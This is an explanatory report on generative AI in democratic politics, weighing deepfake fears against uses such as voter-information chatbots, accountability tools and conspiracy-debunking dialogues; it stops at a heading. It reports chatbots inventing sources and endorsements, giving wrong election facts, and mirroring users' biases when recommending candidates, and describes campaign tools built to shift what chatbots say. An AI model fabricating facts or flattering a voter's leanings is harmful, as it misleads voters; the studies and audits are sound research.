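# Generative AI in democratic politics: possible benefits weighed against deepfake and disinformation fears

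## What generative AI does in politics, and how deepfakes came to dominate the debate

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. It became accessible to most politicians and voters after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose. Candidates have since used generative AI to write fundraising emails, voters to ask what the parties stand for, governments to sort public comments, and propagandists to forge recordings. The forgeries have received most of the public's attention. Whether they deserve it depends on the evidence, which is easier to follow with some understanding of how the software works and what a democracy might want from it.

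### What the software does

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI system behind chatbots. During training, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the next ones slightly more accurate. To write a reply, the model predicts one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After this first stage of training, developers train the model further on people's ratings of its answers so that it follows instructions rather than just continuing text. Neither stage checks every statement for accuracy, so a chatbot can give the wrong date for an election as fluently as the right one.

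Voice cloning uses a model trained on recordings of many speakers to separate what a person says from how their voice sounds. From a short recording of a senator, the software computes a numerical description of the voice and uses it to read any script aloud in that voice. To build most image generators, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a model to remove it. The trained model then starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's written description. Video generators process many frames together so that a face stays consistent as it moves.

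A deepfake is AI-generated media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The same methods can also produce a likeness that the person wants. *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) describes the 2024 campaign of Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old engineer who ran for governor of Tokyo as an independent. His AI avatar answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream, and he finished fifth of 56 candidates.

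Generative AI made drafting, translating, summarising, conversing and fabricating cheap at about the same time. A candidate for county office who could never have afforded a speechwriter or a translator can now get a passable draft in two languages within minutes. Conversation is perhaps the biggest novelty, since voters can't put questions to a leaflet and volunteers can talk to only so many people. Fabrication was already fairly cheap, because anyone could slow down a video, crop a photograph or put a false caption under a real one to make what researchers call cheapfakes. Generative AI added fabrications that used to take skill or a studio, such as a convincing phone call in a politician's voice.

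In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, the media researchers Simon and Altay (2025) point out that AI makes it cheaper to produce a message for a particular voter, but not to get that voter to see it. Advertising space still costs money, and people have no more hours in the day than before. This limits the reach of useful voter guides as much as that of forgeries.

### The jobs a democracy needs done

A democracy has to inform its voters, let people speak and be heard, make collective decisions, and hold officials to account. Generative AI affects all four tasks, and often the same ability both helps and hinders the same one.

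Voters who do not know what a politician has done cannot reward or punish it. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 37% of Americans said they find it difficult to know whether the information they come across is true. A chatbot can explain a ballot measure at whatever level the voter likes, or compare two manifestos, but it can also invent a policy that neither party holds. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a survey of 1,568 likely voters for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. Only 11% had deliberately turned to an AI tool for election information during the 2026 campaign. About four in ten had got such information from an AI-written summary in a search engine, but only 53% of those people had realised that AI wrote it.

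In *How AI might impact democracy*, a brief for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, Read expects generative AI to help people contribute to public consultations when language, schooling or disability makes that difficult. Read also warns that the same software can run fake grassroots campaigns, known as astroturfing, at scale. An office that receives a thousand letters from one program may well stop reading letters, including those from real citizens.

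To make decisions together, people have to draft text and, ideally, deliberate, exchanging reasons before they reach a judgement. An LLM can summarise where a group agrees or propose wording that both sides might accept. It can also draft laws. *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, by Schneier and Sanders, notes that in 2023 a Brazilian city councillor secured passage of the first law written by AI. Legislators with few staff have long borrowed drafts from lobbyists, and AI gives them another source. Whoever sets up the AI system then has some influence over the draft. Schneier and Sanders worry about a similar effect in the executive, where a new leader can change a model's instructions far more easily than the habits of a civil service.

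The clearest example of AI helping to hold officials to account comes from California. Since 2023 the non-profit newsroom CalMatters has collected every floor speech, committee remark and social media post by the state's elected officials, along with their votes and campaign contributions. In 2025, according to Sanders and Schneier, it added an AI feature that searches this record for anomalies, such as a legislator changing position around the time of a large donation. Reporters then check the results. People can also hold the state to account by suing it, but AI's effect there is more mixed. Brazil's courts have used AI since at least 2019 to distribute cases, transcribe hearings and prepare initial orders for signature, and the supreme court's backlog fell in 2025 to its lowest level in 33 years. Lawyers also adopted AI tools, and new cases rose by nearly 40% in five years. Sanders and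 Schneier credit AI with much of the courts' gain, though the smaller backlog alone does not show how much was due to AI rather than other changes in the courts.

Accountability also depends on evidence that people accept. A politician caught on tape can now say AI made the tape. The advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake is called the liar's dividend.

### How the deepfake story took over

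Within months of ChatGPT's release, commentators were predicting a "disinformation nightmare" in 2024, as Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* recalls. Simon and Altay quote others who spoke of "tech-enabled Armageddon" and said that anybody who was not worried was not paying attention. The timing added to the alarm, because this new technology for faking speech arrived just before the 2023–24 election cycle, in which nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. In its 2024 and 2025 reports, the World Economic Forum, which surveys leaders in business, politics and other fields, listed both misinformation and adverse outcomes of AI among the potentially severe risks of the next two years.

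In a large survey of AI researchers cited by Simon and Altay, 86% also expressed serious concern that AI would help falsehoods spread, and 79% that it would be used to manipulate public opinion on a large scale. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies responded by signing an accord against deceptive AI in that year's elections. The New Republic asked at the time whether the attention to AI might be a larger threat than AI itself.

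Simon and Altay attribute the alarm over generative AI to a recurring cycle of panics about new technology, on top of a fear of digital manipulation left over from the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election in 2016. AI companies also had little reason to deny that their products were powerful. Bold predictions won coverage and funding, while politicians wanted to be seen acting before the technology became established. Some people were speaking from experience, having watched digital tools do damage in fragile democracies. The explanation is plausible, but it accounts for why warnings spread more than it shows whether they were right, since a self-interested warning can still be true.

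Alarm about AI in elections continued after 2024. Two weeks before the US midterms of November 2026, Axios published Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026). By the end of that month, NPR had published Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), whose headline was less alarming.

Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) found that 85% of American adults thought it likely or very likely that AI-made political content would spread misleading information about the midterms. The figure was above 80% in every party. Interviewers questioned 1,591 adults between 2 and 4 March, and the margin of error was 2.8 percentage points. However, a handful of misleading videos would be enough to make the prediction come true, and respondents did not have to say how much damage they expected. When the same poll asked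 for the biggest threat to safe and secure elections, 26% chose misleading information, behind voter fraud at 33%. In January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, misleading information had topped the list at 35%. Respondents could pick only one threat, so part of the fall may reflect growing worry about fraud and voter suppression. Still, misleading information did not rise in the public's ranking after generative AI arrived.

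People also doubt their ability to spot fakes. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, reports a 2025 survey of Californians in which 57% were very concerned about the influence of deepfakes and other AI-generated content in elections, and only 8% were very confident that they could tell real content from fake online. By October 2026, 43% of voters said that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign, according to *Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026). That figure is hard to interpret because it leaves out everyone who never discovered the deception and may include people who were briefly unsure and then worked it out.

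The polls are more informative about what voters will tolerate. In the consultants' survey that Greenwood reports, 95% called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 93% still objected if the video was labeled. Objections this strong do not depend on whether the videos change any votes. Fewer objected to an AI version of the candidate's own voice, 84% without disclosure and 80% with it. Opinion split almost evenly on fundraising messages written by AI without disclosure, which 51% rejected.

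### What each camp claims

People who worry about generative AI in politics need not assume that voters are gullible. In *Harmful Hallucinations*, a 2024 report from the University of British Columbia, McKay, Tenove and colleagues argue that generative AI makes existing disinformation tactics cheaper, and that it enables deception, pollutes the information around elections and intensifies harassment. (Disinformation is false content spread by people who know it is false; misinformation is false content whatever the intent.) Brookings describes last-minute fakes that discourage people from voting or show a candidate at an invented event, and a correction that arrives after election day is of little use. The mere possibility of fakes also makes true recordings easier to deny, even if nobody believes a particular fake. Finally, the lack of major disruption in 2024 is weak reassurance about systems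 that keep improving, that can tailor a message to each person and that people talk to every day. On this view, a small effect is enough to do harm if it occurs in a close race or slowly erodes the facts that opponents agree on.

Simon and Altay reply that people worried about deepfakes are focusing on the wrong step. For a forgery to matter, someone must make it, voters must see it, some of them must believe it, and the belief must change what they do. AI mainly helps with the first step, which was never the main obstacle. There are already more falsehoods than people willing to read them, and those people tend to look for stories that suit their side. People are also more likely to believe a blurry clip from a trusted broadcaster than a flawless one from a stranger.

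Simon and Altay also rely on a long record of failed attempts at political persuasion. A 2017 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and estimated the average effect on candidate choice at zero. A later experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small differences in turnout. Much of this research concerns ads and leaflets, which can't argue back as an LLM can. Simon and Altay partly concede this difference when they discuss experiments in which conversations with chatbots did change minds. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections in democracies but not subtler ones, which is a narrower conclusion than their title might suggest.

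*Rewiring Democracy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) accepts that AI can misinform voters and strengthen authoritarians, but treats deepfakes as a small part of the subject. Their case rests mainly on a shortage of labour. In the examples from Japan, Brazil, Germany and California, Sanders and Schneier write, AI does work that people could do perfectly well if there were enough of them. Software that does this work can spread power to outsiders and watchdogs, provided that citizens have some control over how it is built and run. At an event held by the research institute Data & Society (2025), Schneier added that people who see AI only as propaganda will miss its benefits and lose the chance to steer it.

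These two replies to the alarm are harder to combine than they first appear. If attention is scarce and minds are hard to change, a chatbot that explains the parties' tax plans will also struggle to find an audience and have a lasting effect. Someone who dismisses deepfakes because few people saw them cannot consistently praise a civic app with a few thousand users. The worried camp is also inconsistent when it accepts an alarming demonstration as proof of harm but asks for election results before it will believe in a benefit.

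### Four questions for every claim

One way to compare the claimed benefits and harms fairly is to ask of each how many people it reaches, how much it affects each person, how long the effect lasts, and what those people would have used or seen otherwise.

A deepfake's effect on an election depends on several factors multiplied together, so one that reaches many people can still change few votes. In a hypothetical case, a forged recording reaches 500,000 of a state's voters, and one in 200 changes their vote because of it, which makes 2,500 votes. Half of those 2,500 hear a correction and change back before polling day, leaving 1,250. If a doctored photograph or a plain lie would have changed 1,000 of those votes anyway, generative AI has added 250. That could decide a very close race but would not affect the outcome of most others.

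Reach, effect size and duration are all easy to misjudge. View counts don't fully capture reach, because people who have never seen a fake can still come to doubt recordings in general, and a sexual deepfake seen by few people may still drive its target out of politics. The size of an effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Simon and Altay note that studies that ask people how persuasive they find a message report much larger effects than studies that measure whether their attitudes changed. An attitude recorded minutes after a conversation may not last until election day.

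People most often forget to consider what would have happened without AI, and doing so can reduce the estimated benefits as well as the harms. Students at the Technical University of Munich built Wahl.chat, a chatbot that answers questions about the German parties' positions. More than 150,000 people used it within four months, in a country with about 60 million eligible voters. Since 2002, Germany has also had an official online quiz, the Wahl-o-Mat, which matches users with parties. Someone who would otherwise have looked at nothing benefits from everything they learn from the chatbot, while someone who would have taken the quiz anyway benefits only from what the chatbot adds to it, less any errors it introduces.

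## Chatbots as a source of voter information

Students built Wahl.chat specifically to inform voters, but far more people put their political questions to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have tested purpose-built tools mainly in experiments that measure what users learn, and general chatbots mainly in audits that check whether the answers are right, so a good result for one kind of tool is weak evidence about the other.

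### Who asks, and for what

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used LLMs to classify the user messages in 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. Politics came up in 3.9% of them. Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for help with a document, such as a summary or a translation. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued a point. Zu defines politics broadly enough to include a question about a benefit form. In WildChat, the largest of the three collections that Zu combined, elections and voting made up 4.8% of political conversations, or about one in 600 of all conversations.

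These conversations are not a representative sample of chatbot users or voters. WildChat's come from people who used a public ChatGPT service and agreed to the release of what they typed. The second collection comes from a website where visitors compare models, and the third consists of conversations that users chose to publish through share links. Politics appeared in 3.3% of WildChat conversations but 18.7% of the shared ones, presumably because people would rather share political conversations than routine ones. The model used to identify political messages also tends to overcount them. In a check of 3,000 messages, human coders rejected 23% of those it had labelled political.

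*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters conducted in the four days after the British general election of July 2024. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look into current affairs or political issues before the election. However, only 9% of the sample listed chatbots among their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television, so the 13% is best read as an upper estimate.

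Figures for the 2026 US midterms are similar. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October and found that 8% were using chatbots to find election information, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That share equals roughly 20 million US adults and is close to the 11% of likely voters in the political consultants' survey. In May, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reported that 15% of 1,892 registered voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The share was 21% among voters under 35 and 8% among those over 65. Undecided voters, whom a good answer might help most, were less likely to plan on using one (9%) than committed Democrats (15%) or Republicans (17%). In the same poll, 62% expected to use Google Search, which may also show them AI-written summaries.

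Commercial estimates need more caution. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports a calculation by the AI-marketing company Evertune that chatbots receive 650,000 political prompts a week. Zu notes that OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If only one in a thousand concerned politics, that would be 18 million a week. Evertune must have counted something much narrower than Zu did, or missed most of the political messages.

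Some voters ask AI to research their ballot and even to decide whom they should vote for, as Javaid (2026) describes in *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates*. A New York Times article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Who should I vote for?* (2026), includes a Californian Democrat choosing among 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded his ballot to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, asked which candidates fitted his values, and finished in less than half an hour. A voter in Baltimore spent an hour on research that had taken him about 20 hours at the previous election.

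### How a chatbot answers from chosen documents

An LLM's training ends months or years before a voter asks a question. Its training data may include an early version of a ballot measure, or nothing about a county race. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot looks up passages in chosen documents and then answers from them.

California's Proposition 33, on the November 2024 ballot, would have let cities and counties apply rent control to single-family homes and newly built housing. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot how many Californians already live in places with local rent control.

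Developers first cut the official voter guide into short passages. A second model converts each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. When a voter asks a question, the same model converts it too, and the program compares the result with every passage. One common method treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A score near 1 means the texts are similar in meaning, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The passage on existing rent laws might score 0.8, and a passage on the ballot measure's cost to the state might score 0.4. The program then puts the highest-scoring passages into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages, so the LLM's prompt includes the right figure when it writes the reply.

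This can still go wrong if the search misses the right passage because the voter used different words from the guide, if the document is out of date, or if the LLM misreads what it has retrieved. A RAG chatbot also can't help with questions that its documents don't cover, though saying so is better than guessing.

General chatbots now do something similar when they search the web before answering, but the search determines which documents they use. Yamil Velez, a political scientist quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, would prefer election tools to draw on a checked database of candidates and platforms rather than search results.

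### What voters learn from purpose-built tools

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a RAG chatbot in a randomised experiment. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 Californian voters online and gave each of them one of three propositions from the November ballot, on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for drug and theft crimes. Half used BallotBot, which ran on a small OpenAI model and answered only from the state's official voter guide. The other half used the guide itself as a web page, so the groups differed only in how they accessed the same information.

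Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with the chatbot or guide open in the same window and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. The answers to the two basic questions were on the first page or two of the guide, while the three in-depth questions required reading further into it.

The guide group answered 75.7% of in-depth questions correctly, and BallotBot raised this by 13.7 percentage points, to 89.4%. BallotBot users also answered each in-depth question 6.9 seconds (10%) faster. On basic questions they were no more accurate and took 5.5 seconds longer, perhaps because the answer was already at the top of the page. The time saving is less certain than the gain in accuracy. When Ash and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the answering times, which reduces the influence of a few very slow answers, the saving on in-depth questions was no longer statistically distinguishable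 from zero.

BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. Ash and colleagues take this as a sign that people became better at judging their own performance. But wrong answers overall fell by slightly more than half, so users may just have made fewer mistakes to be confident about.

The quiz measured how well participants could look up answers more than how much they learned. About 35% of the messages to BallotBot were survey questions that participants had pasted in. A week later, 1,169 participants took a similar quiz without the chatbot or the guide, and the two groups scored the same. Those who had returned to BallotBot during that week scored about 9 points higher than those who had not, and those who had returned to the guide wrote better explanations of how they meant to vote. Both differences could reflect the kind of people who chose to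 return rather than an effect of returning.

BallotBot did seem to make people more willing to seek further information. At the end of the first survey, 11.6% of its users clicked through to another proposition, compared with 6.8% of the guide group. They also spent 80% longer on a question of their own choosing, but were no more likely to report finding the answer, so some of the extra time may reflect the effort of searching rather than interest. BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. However, only 913 people answered the survey after the election, and 85% of the guide group reported voting on their proposition, which left little room for BallotBot to increase turnout.

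The gains may have faded partly because the chatbot required so little effort from users. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) studied 397 conversations with a chatbot tutor that guided people through news articles without giving them the answers. Fuller explanations were associated with larger knowledge gains only to the extent that users' messages showed them reasoning about the material. This is a correlation among 152 people, so it can't establish that effort caused the learning, but it is consistent with the fading seen a week later.

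Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-o-Mat, typically ask users to respond to about 30 policy statements, then rank the parties by agreement. In a randomised experiment, Germann and co-authors found that using one gave voters lasting knowledge of how close their views were to each party's and changed the choices of some undecided voters, but did not raise turnout. According to Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters*, these tools tend to attract people who are already educated and interested in politics. A chatbot that adjusts to what a person already knows might reach others.

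Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who did not identify with a party. The results were published in PNAS in December 2025. The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation to answer from party platforms, speeches and voter guides, and focused on the issues each user cared about. Users' knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on those issues and about 4 on others. The chatbot had little effect on which party they preferred. Sevi thinks American polarisation may have put these young voters off both parties, and plans to repeat the study in Canada. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), an early version of the paper, also found weaker effects on votes and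 party evaluations than on knowledge.

That may be a good outcome for a voter guide. Its purpose is to tell people accurately where the parties stand, which it can do without changing anyone's mind. If a neutral guide moved many people towards one party, that would need an explanation.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a third team's chatbot, an AI guide that answered questions using Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopaedia of American elections. In a 2024 experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, the team compared the guide with people's preferred sources of election information, which is a more realistic test than a comparison with one official document. People who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and they chose candidates who more closely matched their policy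 preferences. But stated intention to vote, measured minutes after using a helpful tool, is easier to raise than turnout, and BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout. The Stanford team is now planning a trial with VoteMate, an AI assistant that works from the voter's own ballot.

*In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) reports that a chatbot can make people feel better informed without increasing their knowledge. The researchers added a chatbot to a copy of StemWijzer, a popular Dutch voting advice application. Its software recognised the user's question and returned an answer the researchers had written, without using generative AI. In a laboratory experiment with 93 students before the 2023 parliamentary election, chatbot users rated their knowledge at 4.68 on average on a seven-point scale, against 4.12 for users of the plain application. On a test of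 seven factual statements, chatbot users got an average of 3.11 right, against 3.02 for the others. A second experiment, with 144 people recruited in places such as hairdressers and tattoo shops, produced the same pattern.

Both samples were too small to rule out a modest gain in factual knowledge. In the first experiment, the chatbot answered only 48% of typed questions correctly, though most users clicked on ready-made questions instead. In a third experiment, Kamoen and colleagues compared the chatbot with a version of the application that offered the same information through ordinary buttons. People liked the two about equally but looked up information more often with the buttons. Some of the benefit that developers attribute to conversation may therefore come from making explanations easy to access.

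*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) tested a real LLM in this role, deliberately without RAG. Before the 2024 European Parliament election, 331 Germans discussed policies for about ten minutes with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most found it clear and informative, and people with less education were more likely to feel informed afterward. Many also hesitated to trust the chatbot because it did not disclose its sources. Their caution was sensible given the Dutch results, since the study did not test whether what participants learned was true.

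### General chatbots compared with web search

In the most direct test of general chatbots, Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 1,147 British adults to research political topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) or an ordinary search engine. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) and rated true and false statements about all four on a seven-point scale before and after their research.

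Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among search users, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10 points, respectively. After allowing for the topics that people had not researched, the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The plausible range ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so a small advantage for either method remains possible. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

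This result is evidence against the fear that chatbots' fabrications will lead the public to believe more falsehoods, at least on topics like these. The models were trained on many of the thousands of web pages about immigration and climate change. Questions about the deadline for returning a postal ballot or who is running for secretary of state are much harder, because the correct answers differ from state to state and may have changed recently.

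### Which errors have fallen since 2024

In 2024, general chatbots did badly on questions about elections. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* describes two investigations from that year. In February, the American outlet Proof News tested five models and found that their answers about the US election were "often inaccurate, misleading, and even downright harmful". In May, the German newsroom Correctiv reported that Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT-3.5 had given wrong political information and invented sources. Deseret News (2026) reports a case from Utah, where the campaign professional Matt Lusty asked ChatGPT in 2024 whom a "MAGA Republican" should vote for. The chatbot recommended a candidate because of an endorsement the candidate did not have.

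States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) gives good evidence that basic voting information from AI tools has improved. In September and October 2025, researchers for this American non-profit asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search feature how to register in six states and when the primary and general elections would take place there. They found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's 216 answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's 281. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 more responses in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, adding questions about postal voting, polling places, candidates and counting, and found no factual errors.

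The improvement is probably real, but the two rounds are not strictly comparable. The second covered half as many states, and at least 79 of its 402 responses contained only links, with no text that could be wrong. Around 2 February, partway through the study, Google replaced its summaries for many election questions with lists of web pages. Before the change, 55.6% of Google's summaries mentioned the state's official election website. Afterwards, none of the lists mentioned it in words, though the lists included some links to state government pages. When States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, the response mentioned both accuracy and making search more profitable, but an LLM's account of its maker's business decisions is hardly evidence of the company's motives.

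ChatGPT mentioned the official state site in 39.4% of its responses. For questions about the nearest polling place, the figure was 88.2%, probably because ChatGPT did not have the voter's address and had to refer people to the state's lookup tool. A voter who gets correct registration instructions without a link to the registration page is still better off than one who gets the wrong deadline, but the missing link matters more when the answer might be out of date.

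Lists of candidates were the weakest point. The table gives the share of written answers that left out at least one declared candidate.

| Office | ChatGPT | Google AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Attorney general | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| Secretary of state | 28.6% | 42.9% |

Arizona accounted for much of this. At least nine people had declared for governor there, candidates were still filing, and every written answer about that race was incomplete. ChatGPT's answers about candidates for governor averaged between five and six links to Wikipedia, while answers about candidates almost never linked directly to state election sites. States United calls the problem structural, because AI systems do not follow candidate filings as they happen. But it also advises AI companies to connect their chatbots to official filing data, so the obstacle looks more like missing data than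 a limit of the technology. VoteMate already uses ballot data for the voter's area.

Other audits in 2026 were much less favourable. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions on politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% is hard to interpret, since an answer could get every fact right and still fail for its sources. The 36% is more troubling, especially as States United had found a rate of zero a few months earlier.

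Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. States United asked short, standard questions whose answers appear on official websites. Forum AI's questions covered the news more widely. Answers to such questions are longer, so they make more claims, and there may be no official page to copy. *The 2026 Midterms*, by Finn, Bell and colleagues, similarly found that chatbots can invent answers to political questions that need nuance. In Britain, Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* tested five services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election and judged them unreliable enough to call for new regulation. A one-day test can't show a trend, but it is still relevant because voters also tend to ask only once.

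On 2 November 2026, the day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and still getting voting facts wrong. The evidence suggests that the leading chatbots have become much better at routine questions such as how to register, but incomplete lists of candidates and mistakes on broader political questions remain common.

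Source links offer less protection against errors than they seem to. States United cites research commissioned by the New York Times in early 2026, in which 37% to 56% of the answers in Google's AI summaries, depending on the model, made claims the linked pages did not support. The research used general questions rather than questions about elections, but a voter who sees a row of links may reasonably assume that someone has checked them.

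### Slant, and candidates whom chatbots overlook

A chatbot's answer can be accurate and still favour one side through what it includes. Zhu and colleagues cite several studies in which LLMs gave left-of-centre answers to political questionnaires, though a model may behave differently when it describes a candidate to a voter. In the British survey, 62% of people who had used chatbots for political information saw them as neutral. Among those who felt that a chatbot had influenced their perspective, 63% described the influence as liberal and 37% as conservative.

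In the British trial, people who researched a topic came to agree somewhat more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, but the shift was practically the same whether they had used a chatbot or a search engine. The cause of the shift on those four topics was therefore not specific to AI. It could have been the balance of what is available online, or the statements that Luettgau and colleagues chose.

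David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, told the Times that chatbots tend to mirror their users' biases and describe candidates from the user's point of view. In the article's example, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, but when she asked for progressive groups' guides and strategic options, it advised her to back the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over another Democrat to keep a Republican out of the top two. The Republican lost, and both Democrats advanced to the next round.

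Voters who ask a chatbot which candidate to support might well get the same advice from a friend who knows local politics, and voting advice applications also match people with candidates who share their views. An application such as StemWijzer asks everyone the same questions and calculates every match in the same way. A chatbot's recommendation, however, depends on how the user words the request, and nobody else sees the conversation, so journalists and opposing candidates can't easily notice a mistake or slant.

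Velez expects current tools to favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Finn and colleagues also found that chatbots' answers tend to drift towards national politics. These biases are likely to be worst in races for school boards and state legislatures, where voters know least and have the most to gain from asking. Local newspapers do not solve the problem if they cover only the front-runners or have closed. Velez therefore does not dismiss chatbots despite these reservations, since few people will spend hours in a county clerk's office instead.

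### Campaigns that try to change the answers

Campaigns have noticed that voters ask chatbots about candidates. Run for Something (2026), an organisation that recruits young progressives for state and local office, announced a tool called CampSight in June 2026. According to the news site Stocktonia, the software holds conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in real browser sessions, as a voter would, and collects the replies. It then shows a campaign how the chatbots describe its candidate and the opponents, which sources they use, and where their description differs from the candidate's own, and it recommends ways to change the answers. Run for Something had used it to analyse more than 300,000 conversations by its launch.

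This could help a first-time candidate whom chatbots ignore or confuse with someone else, and voters would benefit from the correction too. But the same announcement promises recommendations to "shift the narrative", which is a different aim from correcting mistakes. Campaigns have long written their websites to rank well in search engines. A search result at least shows that a page belongs to a candidate, whereas a chatbot may blend the candidate's wording into what reads like a neutral summary.

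It is still unclear whether these efforts work, and the people selling advice on them have an interest in sounding confident. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that strategists have begun publishing more material in formats they think chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. According to NOTUS, some Democrats see early lessons in a study that a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned on Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign. Stocktonia is more skeptical because campaigns can't see how a model arrives at an answer and have little assurance that it will cite a candidate's own website. A change that works may also stop working when the company updates its model.

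Purpose-built tools are harder to influence in this way because their makers choose the documents, but they are not immune, since campaigns write some of those documents too. California's official guide prints arguments that supporters and opponents submit, and Sevi's chatbot draws on party platforms and speeches. A chatbot that accurately reports a party's platform will tell voters what the party promises, but they need other sources to find out what it did when it last held office.

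## Chatbots that correct false beliefs about elections

Correcting a false belief about an election is harder than telling someone when to register. People who believe that fraud decided the 2020 election usually have reasons, which a neutral voter guide may never address. Researchers have tested LLMs for both debunking, which corrects a false claim after a person has encountered it, and prebunking, which warns the person beforehand.

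### How a correcting dialogue works

Most debunking experiments with chatbots follow a design introduced by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. A participant describes a conspiracy theory they find convincing and explains what persuaded them. An LLM condenses this into one statement, and the participant rates their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then have a three-round conversation with a model that has been given their reasons and instructed to answer them with evidence. Afterwards they rate the same statement again, and sometimes once more after days or weeks. A control group talks to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, which shows how far ratings drift without correction.

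Suppose a woman believes that dead people voted in her state because she saw a voter roll that listed people aged 120. A chatbot can tailor its reply to her evidence, explaining how such entries get onto a roll and whether anyone voted under those names, which a general article on how rare fraud is doesn't do. A well-informed human could do the same, but few people know enough about every theory a stranger might bring up.

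### The 2024 experiments and their corrected data

Costello, Pennycook and Rand originally studied 2,190 people who believed in a wide range of conspiracy theories. Conversations with a chatbot reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Someone who started at 80 on the belief scale would drop to 64 and still think the theory probably true. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot claims they checked as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

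In June 2026, the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its participant screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and the reduction is still about 20% and lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

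### Why it works

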